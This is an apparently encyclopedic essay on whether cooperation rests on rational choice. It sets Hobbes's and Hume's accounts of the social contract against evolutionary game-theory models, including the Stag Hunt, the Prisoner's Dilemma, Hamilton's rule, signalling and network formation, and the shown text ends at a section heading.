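# Whether cooperation needs rational choice: evolved and emergent social contracts in animals and machines

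## Hobbes on bees and ants, and what the question means

A social contract, in political philosophy, is an arrangement for living together that leaves each member better off than having no arrangement. The best-known accounts treat it as an agreement that people bind themselves to because they see what they would lose without one. Since the 1960s, biologists and game theorists have studied cooperation among creatures that make no agreements, from bacteria to wasps, and computer scientists have studied it among simple programs. Whether these cases count against the idea that cooperation rests on rational choice depends largely on what that idea means. Thomas Hobbes, who did as much as anyone to popularize it, had already considered bees and ants.

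In chapter 17 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth", Hobbes argues that people escape a condition of war only by setting up a power strong enough to frighten them into keeping their word. Covenants "without the sword, are but words". A crowd whose members each follow their own judgment cannot defend itself, because they disagree about how to use their strength and their efforts cancel out. Even a crowd that unites to win a war starts fighting again once the common enemy has gone. Hobbes then considers the objection that bees and ants live sociably, although they follow only their own judgments and appetites and have no speech with which to tell one another what would benefit them all. He gives six reasons why people cannot do the same.

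1. People compete for honour and dignity, and envy, hatred and finally war grow out of the competition. Bees and ants do not compete in this way.
2. Among these creatures the common good does not differ from the private good, so each one, in pursuing its own, brings about the good of all. A man takes his pleasure in comparing himself with other men.
3. Having no reason, the creatures see no fault in the management of their common business. A great many people think themselves wiser than their governors, and their efforts at reform end in civil war.
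4. The creatures have some use of voice but lack the art of words, with which people make good look evil and evil look good, and so spread discontent.
5. Creatures without reason cannot tell an injury (a wrong) from mere damage, so they take no offence while they are at ease. People are at their most troublesome when they are most at ease.
6. The agreement of these creatures is natural. People agree only by covenant, which is artificial, and it takes a common power to make a covenant last.

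Reason gets surprisingly little credit here. Fault-finding, persuasive speech and the sense of having suffered a wrong all depend on reason or language, and Hobbes counts each of them as a cause of strife. So he does not hold that all cooperation needs rational choice, and he concedes outright that bees manage without it. His claim is about people, whose wants set them against one another and whose cleverness gives them more to quarrel over. (Whether he was right about bees is another matter: entomologists have since found coercion inside the hive, which sits badly with his second reason.)

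### Hume's rowers

David Hume, writing some ninety years later, agreed with Hobbes that justice is artificial but denied that it begins with a covenant. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that people come to leave one another's possessions alone through a convention that "is not of the nature of a promise". His example is two men rowing a boat. Neither has promised the other anything, but each pulls his oar on the assumption that the other will too. The rule about possessions develops gradually in a similar way, as people repeatedly experience the harm of breaking it. The same experience assures them that others have come to feel the same interest in keeping it. Hume says that languages and the use of gold and silver as money become established in this way too.

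The example reflects an objection about the order of explanation, since promising is itself a convention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reconstructs the dispute, Hobbes explains government by contracts, but contracts also rest on convention and so could not exist in a pure state of nature. At least some shared practices must come before any agreement, and language is a clear example. Bertrand Russell remarked that nobody can well imagine a parliament of speechless elders meeting to agree to call a cow a cow.

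By Hume's own account, the rowers do a fair amount of thinking. For him, a convention needs no promise, but the parties must have a sense of common interest that they express to one another and that both know about. Hume does doubt that people in a wild state could ever have learned the advantages of society by study and reflection alone. He credits its beginnings to sexual attraction, family affection and habit, which accustom children to living with others before anyone has a theory of it.

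The philosopher David Lewis built on those beliefs in his book *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) judges his account to be arguably still the received view. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in a group's behaviour. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers general conformity so long as nearly everyone else conforms. There must also be another regularity that could have served instead. All this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that this credits people with too much understanding of themselves. He imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members have never conceived of an alternative, yet their language is still a convention.

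In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* (2008), the game theorist Ken Binmore argues that Lewis's requirement would make it almost impossible for a new convention to take hold in a large society. He thinks the rowers hardly think at all and adjust their rhythm unconsciously until the boat runs smoothly. That is probably truer to rowing than to Hume's text, in which the parties express their interest to each other. But it shows how easily the same behaviour can be explained with or without beliefs, and an observer can't tell which explanation is correct by watching the boat.

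### Cooperation, coordination, altruism, contract

Biologists define cooperation without requiring a shared aim. The everyday word suggests one, but including it would settle the question about bees by definition. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, count a behaviour as cooperation if it benefits another individual and if natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition excludes accidental benefits. Elephant dung benefits dung beetles, but elephants do not produce it because it helps beetles. Similarly, two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste both benefit, but this alone does not make them cooperators. If one of them evolves to produce more waste because a thriving neighbour sends more food back, it is cooperating. The definition extends easily to creatures that learn or deliberate if we require the benefit to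 the other to be part of the reason why the actor evolved, learned or chose the behaviour. The actor does not need to know about the benefit.

Altruism is narrower than cooperation. An altruistic act lowers the actor's lifetime payoff and raises another's, whether or not the actor has kind feelings. For animals, West and colleagues measure the payoff in offspring. If an animal helps to raise another's young and gains later because it lives in a larger and safer group, they call this mutual benefit rather than altruism, even if helping seemed to lower the animal's payoff that season.

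Coordination means matching one's action to what others do, where everyone gains from a match. Drivers coordinate when they all keep to the left, and they would do equally well if they all kept to the right. Interests may partly conflict, as when two people want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each would still rather eat at the other's choice than eat alone.

"Social contract" can mean a stable pattern of mutually beneficial behaviour (the weak sense) or an agreement that gives its parties obligations (the strong sense). Much of the disagreement about animals comes from switching between these senses. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who applies evolutionary game theory to such questions, uses the weak sense in *Natural Social Contracts* (2013), where he holds that social contracts have evolved in many species.

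Hobbes plainly meant the strong sense. In his covenant every man, in effect, tells every other that he gives up his right of governing himself to some man or assembly, on condition that the other does the same. Chapter 18 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (2007, in Jonathan Bennett's modern English) sets out the consequences. Those who voted against the sovereign are bound along with those who voted for him. Subjects may not transfer their obedience without his permission, and deposing him is an injustice. He cannot break the covenant, because he never made one with them. None of these terms applies to bees. Hume allows for both senses but puts the convention first. The ideas of justice, property, right and obligation come afterwards, and he thinks no one can understand them without first understanding the convention.

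### Three meanings of "rational"

The word "rational" is also ambiguous. Alex Kacelnik, who studies animal behaviour, pointed out in 2006 that philosophers and psychologists tend to mean one thing by it, economists another, and biologists a third.

To philosophers and psychologists, a rational agent deliberates, choosing an action because, given its beliefs, that action best serves its preferences. Rationality in this sense depends on the process behind the act, so it excludes good results reached by luck or reflex but includes well-reasoned decisions that turn out badly.

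Economists usually require only that rational choices be consistent. Someone who chooses apples over bread and bread over cheese should choose apples over cheese. An agent whose choices are consistent behaves as though it were ranking the options, and the economist need not care what goes on inside it. Binmore explains payoffs in game theory the same way, so that a larger payoff for one outcome means the player would choose it over the alternative. On this view, preferences summarise choices rather than cause them.

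Biologists call an animal rational if it behaves as if it were maximising something, normally its fitness. West and colleagues describe natural selection as producing organisms that act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness, which combines an individual's own reproduction with its effect on the reproduction of its relatives. The animal need not calculate anything, because selection has favoured such behaviour over many generations.

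Behaviour can be rational in one of these senses but not in another. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) write in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* that work by Kacelnik and two colleagues shows the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. They are not sufficient because an animal that always preferred poisonous berries to wholesome ones would be consistent but would soon die.

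The claim that cooperation rests on rational choice therefore depends on what "rational choice" means. If it means only acting as if one were maximising, then a well-adapted bee chooses rationally, and the claim is nearly impossible to refute because it is no longer about reasoning. The claim has real content only if "rational choice" means choosing an action because, given one's beliefs, it best serves one's preferences, which people sometimes do and bacteria do not.

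### Two games and an equilibrium

Two games recur in the literature on this question. In each, two players choose between two actions without knowing each other's choice. The numbers give the payoff to the player whose actions label the rows. For people they represent preferences, and for animals or microbes they can represent reproduction.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the economist Robert Sugden, two academics exchange houses for a sabbatical. Each can look after the other's house or leave it in a mess, which is more comfortable.

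| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating (4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 2 rather than 1 if the other defects). Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, at 3 each, to mutual defection, at 2 each. A player who cooperates gives up 1 and adds 2 to the other player's score. If the two meet only once and their choices have no other effects, cooperating is altruism as defined above.

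The Stag Hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, and any of them can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while his partner runs after a hare gets nothing. The payoffs here are from Skyrms.

| Stag Hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hare | 2 | 2 |

Now the best action depends on what the partner does. When Hume returned to the rowers in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he described an undertaking with this structure, which profits everyone if all do their part but "loses all advantage if only one perform".

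A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The mathematician John Nash made it the basic notion of his theory of games without coalitions in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. To find the equilibria, one checks for each pair of actions whether either player would do better by switching. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either of two cooperators could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting, and a cooperator facing a defector could raise theirs from 1 to 2. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switched from it would drop from 2 to 1.

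The Stag Hunt has two equilibria of this kind. Two stag hunters have no reason to change (3 would become 2), and neither have two hare hunters (2 would become 0). Skyrms takes the stag-hunting equilibrium to represent the social contract and the hare-hunting one to represent the state of nature before it. Everyone is better off under the contract, but getting there takes trust. If a hunter thinks his partner will go for the stag with probability *p*, he can expect 3*p* from joining him and a certain 2 from hunting hare, so joining pays only when *p* is above two-thirds. At even odds the hare is the better bet. (When *p* is exactly two-thirds he is indifferent, and there is a third equilibrium in which both players choose at random with those odds.)

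The second game also gives Hobbes's remarks about honour a precise form, although he had no such table. Suppose each hunter cares only about finishing ahead of his partner. Two hunters who make the same choice finish level, and if they choose differently, the hare hunter finishes 2 ahead. Hare is then the better choice whatever the partner does, so hunting stag together is no longer an equilibrium. It would still be one for creatures that do not compare themselves with their neighbours. On this reading, Hobbes's bees and men face the same material payoffs but want different things.

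The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't specify how the players reach one. Binmore gives two reasons to be interested in it. First, if a game has a rational solution, and all the players know this and know that the others know it, that solution must be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player would have a reason to deviate from it. Second, if payoffs measure fitness, a process that keeps replacing less fit behaviour with fitter behaviour can settle stably only at a Nash equilibrium. He calls the study of ideally rational players "eductive" game theory and the study of trial-and-error adjustment "evolutive", and observes that the players in the evolutive kind may be fish or insects. Because either reasoning or trial and error can lead to an equilibrium, the payoff tables are useful for comparing wasps with people, but finding a population at an equilibrium is no evidence that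 any of its members reasoned.

Reasoning also doesn't guarantee the better equilibrium. If both players hunt hare, each is doing the best he can given what the other does, and Binmore insists that nobody can call them irrational. He thinks talking alone would prove little in his version of the game, since a player who means to defect still gains by persuading the other to cooperate. But that argument depends on his payoffs. In Skyrms's table, a hare hunter gets 2 whatever his partner does, so he gains nothing by persuading his partner to hunt stag, which makes his word more credible.

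### Arising, lasting and binding

"Does cooperation rest on rational choice?" is at least three questions, and evidence from an animal or a program can be relevant to one but not the others.

Hobbes says that bees and ants cooperate without reasoning, but that people need a covenant to do so. Hume says that human conventions grow out of family life and repeated experience, without a founding agreement. In terms of the payoff tables, to ask whether cooperation can arise without reasoning is to ask how a population of hare hunters comes to hunt stag, or how cooperators gain a foothold in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

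Whether cooperation can last without reasoning is a separate question from whether it can start that way. The two differ even for Hobbes, whose crowd unites for one war and then dissolves. He thought that only fear of a common power could hold people to their agreements, while Hume relied on each person's expectation that the others would go on as before. An arrangement might also start without reasoning but need it to continue, or start as a deliberate bargain and continue from habit long after everyone has forgotten the reasons for it.

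Philosophers disagree about whether an arrangement that merely evolved can create obligations. If a rower stops pulling, the boat turns in circles and his partner will be annoyed, but the payoffs alone don't determine whether he has also wronged his partner.

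## Mathematical models of cooperation without reasoning

Whether hare hunters can come to hunt stag without anyone thinking it through is partly a mathematical question. To answer it, one needs a rule for how behaviour spreads that makes no mention of beliefs or plans. Evolutionary game theorists most often use the replicator equation:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy *i*, and d*x*ᵢ/d*t* is the rate at which that share changes. *f*ᵢ is the average payoff to players of strategy *i*, and *F* is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy with an above-average payoff becomes more common, and it spreads faster when its advantage is larger. A strategy that nobody plays stays at zero, so the equation describes how a behaviour spreads once somebody has started it.

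With only two strategies the equation becomes simpler. Let *x* be the share of cooperators, and let *g* be the payoff gap, meaning what cooperators earn on average minus what defectors earn on average. Then:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)*g*

As long as both types exist, *x*(1 − *x*) is positive, so the sign of *g* determines whether cooperation spreads or declines. An explanation of why cooperation spreads must therefore show what makes *g* positive.

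The equation can describe reproduction, with no need for animals to compare strategies or payoffs. If payoffs are rates of producing offspring and offspring behave like their parents, the number of *i*-players grows at the rate *f*ᵢ and the whole population grows at the rate *F*, so the share of *i*-players grows at the rate *f*ᵢ − *F*.

The equation can also describe imitation. Suppose each person occasionally looks at someone else at random and, if that person is doing better, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. Defectors come across cooperators with a frequency of *x*(1 − *x*), and when *g* is positive they switch in proportion to *g*. This gives the same equation, apart from its speed. The exact rule for copying matters little. *Invasion of optimal social contracts* (Lütz, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) uses a rule in which people sometimes copy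 a neighbour who is doing worse, but less often than one who is doing better, and the average behaviour still moves towards the strategy with the higher payoff.

Neither breeding nor copying involves working out what would happen if everyone behaved differently, as the parties to a Hobbesian covenant must. Copying success is arguably a little like reasoning, though, since an imitator has to see how well others are doing.

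### Why defection takes over

Suppose a large population plays the house-sitters' Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Everyone then has the same chance *x* of meeting a cooperator. A cooperator earns 3*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x* on average, and a defector earns 4*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 + 2*x*. The gap *g* is −1 for every *x*, so the share of cooperators falls until none are left.

The share of cooperators also falls quickly. With *g* at −1, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time, so a population that is 99% cooperators becomes 99% defectors in a little over nine units. The average payoff is 2 + *x*, so it drops from nearly 3 to nearly 2 over that time. Selection in this model makes everyone worse off by favouring whichever type has the higher payoff at each moment.

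Some joint tasks are easier than this. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) adapts Hume's example of two rowers. If the men sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each prefers to row whatever the other does. Skyrms calls this game Prisoner's Delight. With his payoffs *g* is +1, so cooperation takes over as surely as defection does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a lone rower only turns the boat in circles, and the game is a Stag Hunt. If they are in the first boat but are very tired and have no dinner waiting, each prefers not to row, whatever the other does, and the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma.

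Any account of how cooperation evolves in a Prisoner's Dilemma must therefore either use a game that isn't really a Prisoner's Dilemma or drop the assumption that players are paired at random. Skyrms says that every successful account of the real Dilemma drops that assumption.

### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to meet cooperators more often than they would under random pairing. In a simple model, each player meets its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If *x* is the share of cooperators in the population, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x* and a defector meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*x*, a difference of *r*.

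The four payoffs of the Dilemma all come from one recipe. Everyone starts with 2, gains 2 if the partner cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating. Cooperators pay 1 more than defectors, but they also receive the benefit of 2 more often, by the margin *r*. Therefore:

*g* = 2*r* − 1

Cooperation grows if *r* is above 1/2 and shrinks if *r* is below it. For any benefit *b* and cost *c*, the same steps give *g* = *rb* − *c*, so cooperation grows when *rb* is greater than *c*. This is Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964. Among relatives, *r* is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. Hamilton used the same four payoffs in a 1971 example and found that the incentive to let the partner down was exactly zero between siblings.

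Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, derives the rule in this way and uses it to correct a common shortcut. The shortcut, which appears in Hamilton's 1971 paper, is to add a fraction *r* of the partner's payoff to one's own and then treat the result as an ordinary game. This works for the siblings, but it fails for clones, whose *r* is 1, if a defector earns 7 against a cooperator and the other payoffs stay the same. The shortcut then predicts a mixture of cooperators and defectors. But clones only meet their own type, so cooperators earn 3, defectors earn 2, and cooperation must win. The shortcut fails because the simple form of the rule assumes that helping lowers the helper's payoff and raises the partner's by the same amounts whatever the partner does, and a payoff of 7 violates that assumption.

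The algebra does not require altruists to be related. Hamilton wrote that it makes no difference whether they end up together because they are relatives, because they recognise one another, or because the gene for altruism also affects where they like to live. The economist Theodore Bergstrom treats the general case in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, where he defines an index of assortativity and calculates it for relatives who inherit their behaviour either genetically or culturally. Assortment can also be negative, meaning that unlike types meet more often than they would by chance, and then behaviour that harms others at a cost to oneself can spread.

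Skyrms claims that every explanation of altruism works through assortment. For a game with a fixed benefit and cost in a large population, this is close to arithmetic, because *g* cannot be positive unless cooperators receive help more often than defectors do. The empirical question is what brings cooperators together, and whether it does so often enough.

### What repetition explains

Playing the game repeatedly with the same partner is one way to produce assortment. It is also the oldest answer, given by both Hobbes and Hume. Hobbes's "Foole" thinks it reasonable to break covenants when doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that nobody would knowingly admit such a person to a society formed for defence. Hume observed that people learn to do services for others because they foresee that the others will return them.

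Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, turns this into a calculation. Two players stay together, and after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a probability of 0.6 that they will play another. On average they play 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 rounds. (Nobody knows which round is the last, so nobody can reason backwards from it.) In the version that Skyrms gives in his 2007 lecture, there are only two strategies. Always Defect does what its name suggests. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the round before. (The 2001 address has a strategy called Trigger in its place, which also cooperates at first and retaliates against defectors, and the payoffs are the same.)

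Two Tit for Tat players cooperate throughout and earn 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. Two unconditional defectors earn 2 × 2.5 = 5 each. If a Tit for Tat player meets an unconditional defector, the defector earns 4 and the Tit for Tat player earns 1 in the first round, and both earn 2 per round over the expected 1.5 rounds that follow. That gives the defector 7 and the Tit for Tat player 4.

| Repeated game | Other plays Tit for Tat | Other always defects |
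|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always Defect | 7 | 5 |

The best reply to Tit for Tat is now Tit for Tat, and the best reply to Always Defect is Always Defect, so the payoff table is a Stag Hunt. If a share *x* of the population plays Tit for Tat, the payoff to Tit for Tat minus the payoff to Always Defect is 1.5*x* − 1, which is positive only when *x* is above two-thirds. A population that starts evenly divided between the two strategies therefore ends up with only defectors.

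If the chance of another round is *w*, the same calculation puts the threshold at (1 − *w*)/*w*, which falls as *w* rises but stays above zero as long as *w* is below 1. When *w* is below 1/2, no share is large enough and the repeated game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. When *w* is 0.9, Tit for Tat spreads from any share above one-ninth. Repetition therefore explains how cooperation can last, but not how it starts. A single Tit for Tat player among defectors always does worse than they do, because it loses 1 in the first round and never meets another cooperator who would let it make up the loss.

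Skyrms finds the same result in John Maynard Smith's haystack model, which looks quite different. Field mice settle in haystacks at random each autumn, play the Prisoner's Dilemma and breed there for several generations, and scatter when farmers take the haystacks down in spring. Defectors take over any haystack they share with cooperators, but a haystack of cooperators produces more mice than a haystack of defectors. If each founder's payoff is the number of its descendants in spring, the game between founders is also a Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium in which all cooperate and another in which none do.

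Robert Axelrod and Hamilton suggested in 1981 that reciprocity might have begun among relatives, and the payoffs in the table show why this helps. Suppose that a few Tit for Tat players appear among defectors and meet each other with probability *r*. They earn 7.5*r* + 4(1 − *r*), while the defectors around them earn 5, so they spread if *r* is above 2/7. In the single game, *r* would have to be more than 1/2. Cooperation can therefore start among siblings, for whom *r* is 1/2, if they meet repeatedly but not if they meet only once. Once Tit for Tat players make up more than two-thirds of the population, they spread even if they meet others at random.

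### Why rare mistakes favour the hare

The outlook for cooperation is much worse among unrelated strangers who meet at random. In Skyrms's Stag Hunt, the payoff from hunting stag minus the payoff from hunting hare is 3*x* − 2, where *x* is the share of stag hunters. Under the replicator equation, a population with a share below two-thirds returns to hunting hare, so a few initial stag hunters go hungry and disappear. Lütz and colleagues call such a threshold an invasion barrier.

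Random mistakes can move a population from hare hunting to stag hunting, but the reverse change can be far more likely. Suppose each of thirty hunters chooses whatever would have been best against the previous round's mixture, but does the opposite by mistake one time in a hundred. If all are hunting hare, about twenty must make the mistake in the same round before stag hunting becomes worthwhile. If all are hunting stag, about ten mistakes are enough to return the population to hare hunting. Each extra simultaneous mistake makes the event about a hundred times less likely, so the change to stag hunting is at least a hundred billion billion times rarer than the change back. Both changes eventually happen, but the population spends almost all of its time hunting hare.

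Game theorists call a state stochastically stable if a population keeps spending a substantial part of its time there even as mistakes become extremely rare. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved that in games of this kind (two players, two actions, and two equilibria in which either player would do worse by switching alone), the risk-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable one. In that equilibrium, both players take the action that is better when the partner is equally likely to take either one, which here is hunting hare. Skyrms remarks that the model shows how a social contract might decay into the state of nature, whereas a theory of the contract's origin needs to explain the opposite change.

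The result is less gloomy than it looks, because the long run can be extremely long. In the example of the thirty hunters, even the easier jump, from stag to hare, has a chance of roughly one in four trillion per round. Ellison (1993) argues more generally, in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, that history largely determines what people do in large populations with random meetings. A population that already hunts stag would in practice continue to do so.

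Ellison also found that this protection vanishes when people deal only with their neighbours. In a ring, each of the thirty hunters hunts once per round with each neighbour, and all of them start by hunting stag. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, the stag hunters on either side of them now have one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare. They would earn 3 in total from stag and 4 from hare, so they switch. Their neighbours follow in the next round, and the whole ring is hunting hare fourteen rounds after the mistake. With an error rate of one in a hundred, two neighbours make this mistake together about once every 330 rounds.

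### The secret handshake

If stag hunters could tell each other apart from hare hunters, they could hunt stag together and avoid going hungry when paired with hare hunters. Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) shows that a signal is enough, even if it has no prior meaning and sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. A mutant in a population of hare hunters sends a signal that nobody else is using, hunts stag with anyone who sends the same signal, and hunts hare with everyone else. It earns 2 with the natives, the same as they earn, and 3 with other mutants. If mutants make up a share *x* of the population, they earn *x* more than the natives on average. This advantage is positive from the beginning, so mutants don't need to reach a minimum share before they can spread.

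Mutants spread slowly at first because they are rare and seldom meet. At a share of 1% the gap is only 0.01, and it takes about a hundred units of time for them to become common. The signal also has to be more or less unused. If some hare hunters already send it for other reasons, a mutant will occasionally wait for a stag while its partner chases a hare. Handshakers then spread only if they make up more than two-thirds of those who send the signal, which is the earlier two-thirds barrier applied only to senders. Skyrms reports a remedy by Kevin Zollman, who found that when individuals interact with neighbours, the signal needs to be secret only locally and can mean anything elsewhere in the population.

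In a Stag Hunt, the signal can later lose its meaning without doing harm. Once everyone hunts stag, an impostor who sends the signal but hunts hare earns 2 while the others earn 3, whereas an impostor in a Prisoner's Dilemma earns 4. The signal therefore starts cooperation in either game but protects it only in the Stag Hunt. Skyrms notes in his survey of natural social contracts that adding just two signals to the Stag Hunt makes stag hunting the more common evolutionary outcome. With many signals, a finite population with mutation spends almost all its time hunting stag, which reverses the earlier result about rare mistakes.

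*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulated 1,800 agents with a hundred available signals, which reduced the sender's payoff by different amounts. Each agent inherited a list of the signals it would respond to by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation survived but never took over, and in most encounters one player cooperated while the other defected. Signals that attracted cooperation spread, exploiters adopted them, and new signals replaced them. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation became nearly universal and the population settled on a few signals that reduced payoffs only slightly. This contrast agrees with Robson's argument, but cooperation was easy to reach in this version of the Stag Hunt. Hunting stag gave the higher payoff once a third of the population did it, so a population split evenly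 between the two actions would move towards stag even without signals.

### Copying people one does not deal with

Ellison's hunters failed to cooperate because they chose the best reply to their immediate neighbours. They do cooperate if they copy successful hunters instead and can see far enough.

Now suppose four stag hunters stand in a row on the same ring and everyone else hunts hare. Every hare hunter earns 4 from two hunts. The stag hunters at the two ends of the row earn 3, because each has a hare hunter on one side, and the two in the middle earn 6. Everyone then adopts whichever strategy has the higher average payoff among the people they can see, including themselves.

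If hunters see only their immediate neighbours, the hare hunter next to the block of stag hunters sees one stag hunter, who earns 3. Hare hunters earn 4, so he stays with hare. The stag hunter at the end of the block sees stag hunters earning an average of 4.5 and hare hunters earning 4, so he stays with stag. The block therefore does not change size. If hunters can see two places in each direction, the hare hunter next to the block also sees a stag hunter from the middle of it. Stag hunters then average 4.5 against 4 for hare hunters, so he switches. The block gains one hunter at each end in every round until it fills the ring.

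Skyrms credits Eshel, Sansone and Shaked with the 1999 observation that the people one interacts with need not be the people one imitates. In biology, a plant may compete with the plants beside it but scatter its seeds widely. If the interaction and imitation neighbourhoods are the same size, stag hunting may spread or get stuck in patches, depending on the payoffs. It spreads robustly if the imitation neighbourhood is wide enough.

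Ellison's model has the same ring and payoffs, but its hunters choose the best reply to what their neighbours did. By the economist's standard, they are more rational, at least in the short term, than hunters who merely copy whoever is prospering. Yet the best-reply hunters give up hunting stag, while the imitators end up hunting it. An imitator who switches from hare to join the block of stag hunters is making a mistake by the economist's standard, since he would earn 3 instead of 4 if nobody else moved. He gains from switching because his neighbour also switches in the next round.

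### Networks that rewire themselves

Models with signals or neighbourhoods assume some existing structure. Skyrms and Pemantle's *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (2000) lets the structure form through experience. A few stag hunters and hare hunters start by visiting one another at random. Each keeps a weight for every other member and visits them with probabilities proportional to those weights. After a meeting, each adds its payoff to its weight for the other. This is about the simplest kind of trial-and-error learning, and it requires no knowledge of what the other person is like.

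Suppose a stag hunter knows one other stag hunter and one hare hunter, and gives each a weight of 1. Visiting the hare hunter earns nothing and leaves the weights unchanged. One successful hunt with the other stag hunter raises that partner's weight to 4, and the chance of visiting the same partner again rises from 50% to 80%. In time, stag hunters visit only each other. Hare hunters also end up visiting only their own kind, even though they earn 2 from anybody. This happens because the weight a hare hunter gives another hunter grows when either visits the other, and stag hunters stop visiting.

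The sorting gives stag hunting the higher payoff even when few people practise it. If players occasionally imitate the most successful strategy, the hare hunters switch to hunting stag. The outcome depends on how quickly the network adjusts compared with how often players reconsider their strategy. Skyrms reports that if the network adjusts quickly and players seldom reconsider, stag hunters find each other and prosper, and stag hunting takes over the group. If the network adjusts slowly, meetings stay close to random for a long time. Hare hunters then do better more often than not, and players who reconsider copy them.

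The outcome also depends on how players revise their strategies. If they adopt the best reply to the last partner they met, instead of imitating the most successful player, the group splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet. As on the ring, the rule that looks more rational for the individual leaves some players stuck with the lower payoff. When learners gradually forget old experience, stable cliques always form eventually, but Pemantle and Skyrms (2004), in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, found that the time this takes is very sensitive to the rate of forgetting. The eventual outcome may therefore be a poor guide to what anyone would observe.

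Lütz and colleagues describe another way for a population to overcome the barrier to a better norm. In their model, people play a Stag Hunt in every group they belong to, and in one group they also receive a bonus for differing from the other members. If the bonus is moderate, a handful of people who adopt the better norm will convert everyone, and the norm survives after the bonus ends. If the bonus is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the two norms coexist. Lütz and colleagues treat the bonus as a policy for promoting diversity, so somebody presumably has to design it. The model therefore explains reform better than it explains how cooperation first arose among creatures that don't design policies.

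Skyrms points out that with the handshake, the wide imitation neighbourhood and the rewired network, a small number of cooperators can create enough assortment to get started, and that once everyone is hunting stag, the assortment can fade without ending cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the assortment would have to continue for cooperation to last.

### Where evolution and rational choice part

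Rational-choice theory and evolutionary theory give the same threshold for cooperation in the stag hunt. A reasoning hunter becomes willing to hunt stag when he thinks the probability that his partner will do the same is two-thirds, which is also the share of stag hunters above which stag hunting spreads among creatures that don't reason. The thresholds match because the two theories calculate payoffs in the same way. Under random pairing, a strategy's average payoff is the average of its payoffs against each kind of partner, weighted by how common that kind is. A rational player makes the same calculation with beliefs in place of population shares. Both theories therefore find the same Nash equilibria, and both have difficulty explaining how a population moves from one equilibrium to another. A hare hunter who reasons has to change his mind about what the others will do, and Skyrms complains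 that game theory based on rational choice explains little about how that happens.

The agreement no longer holds with assortment. Suppose that half the population cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and that *r* is 0.6. Cooperators meet other cooperators 80% of the time and earn 2.6 on average. Defectors meet cooperators 20% of the time and earn 2.4. Cooperation spreads until everyone plays a strategy that does worse than defection against every possible partner. Universal cooperation is then stable, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium of the game. Skyrms told the interviewer Richard Marshall that non-random meetings can allow irrational behaviour to persist or even take over.

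He traces the difference to two ways of calculating an expected payoff. The statistician Leonard Savage weighed each outcome by the probability of the circumstances, which is the same whatever one does. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey weighed it by the probability of the circumstances given that one acts in a certain way. Random pairing corresponds to Savage's formula and assortment to Jeffrey's. If cooperators tend to meet cooperators, Jeffrey's formula correctly predicts how fast they multiply. But it doesn't follow that a person in that population ought to cooperate. She has already been paired with either a cooperator or a defector, and in both cases she would earn 1 more by defecting. As a cooperator, she is more likely to have a cooperative partner, but defecting once would not change who her partner is.

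Jeffrey proposed his formula as a theory of rational decision, so how far evolution departs from rationality depends partly on which theory of rationality one accepts. It also depends on which game one is describing. In the whole repeated game, Tit for Tat is the best reply to itself (7.5 against 7), and a calculating player could choose it for that reason, though its cooperation looks irrational in a single round. Relatives who meet only once have no such repeated game to give each of them a selfish reason to cooperate. Two clones that help each other maximise their inclusive fitness and so count as rational in the biologist's sense, but either would defect if it could deliberate and cared only about its own offspring.

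## Models of fair division, and what such models can explain

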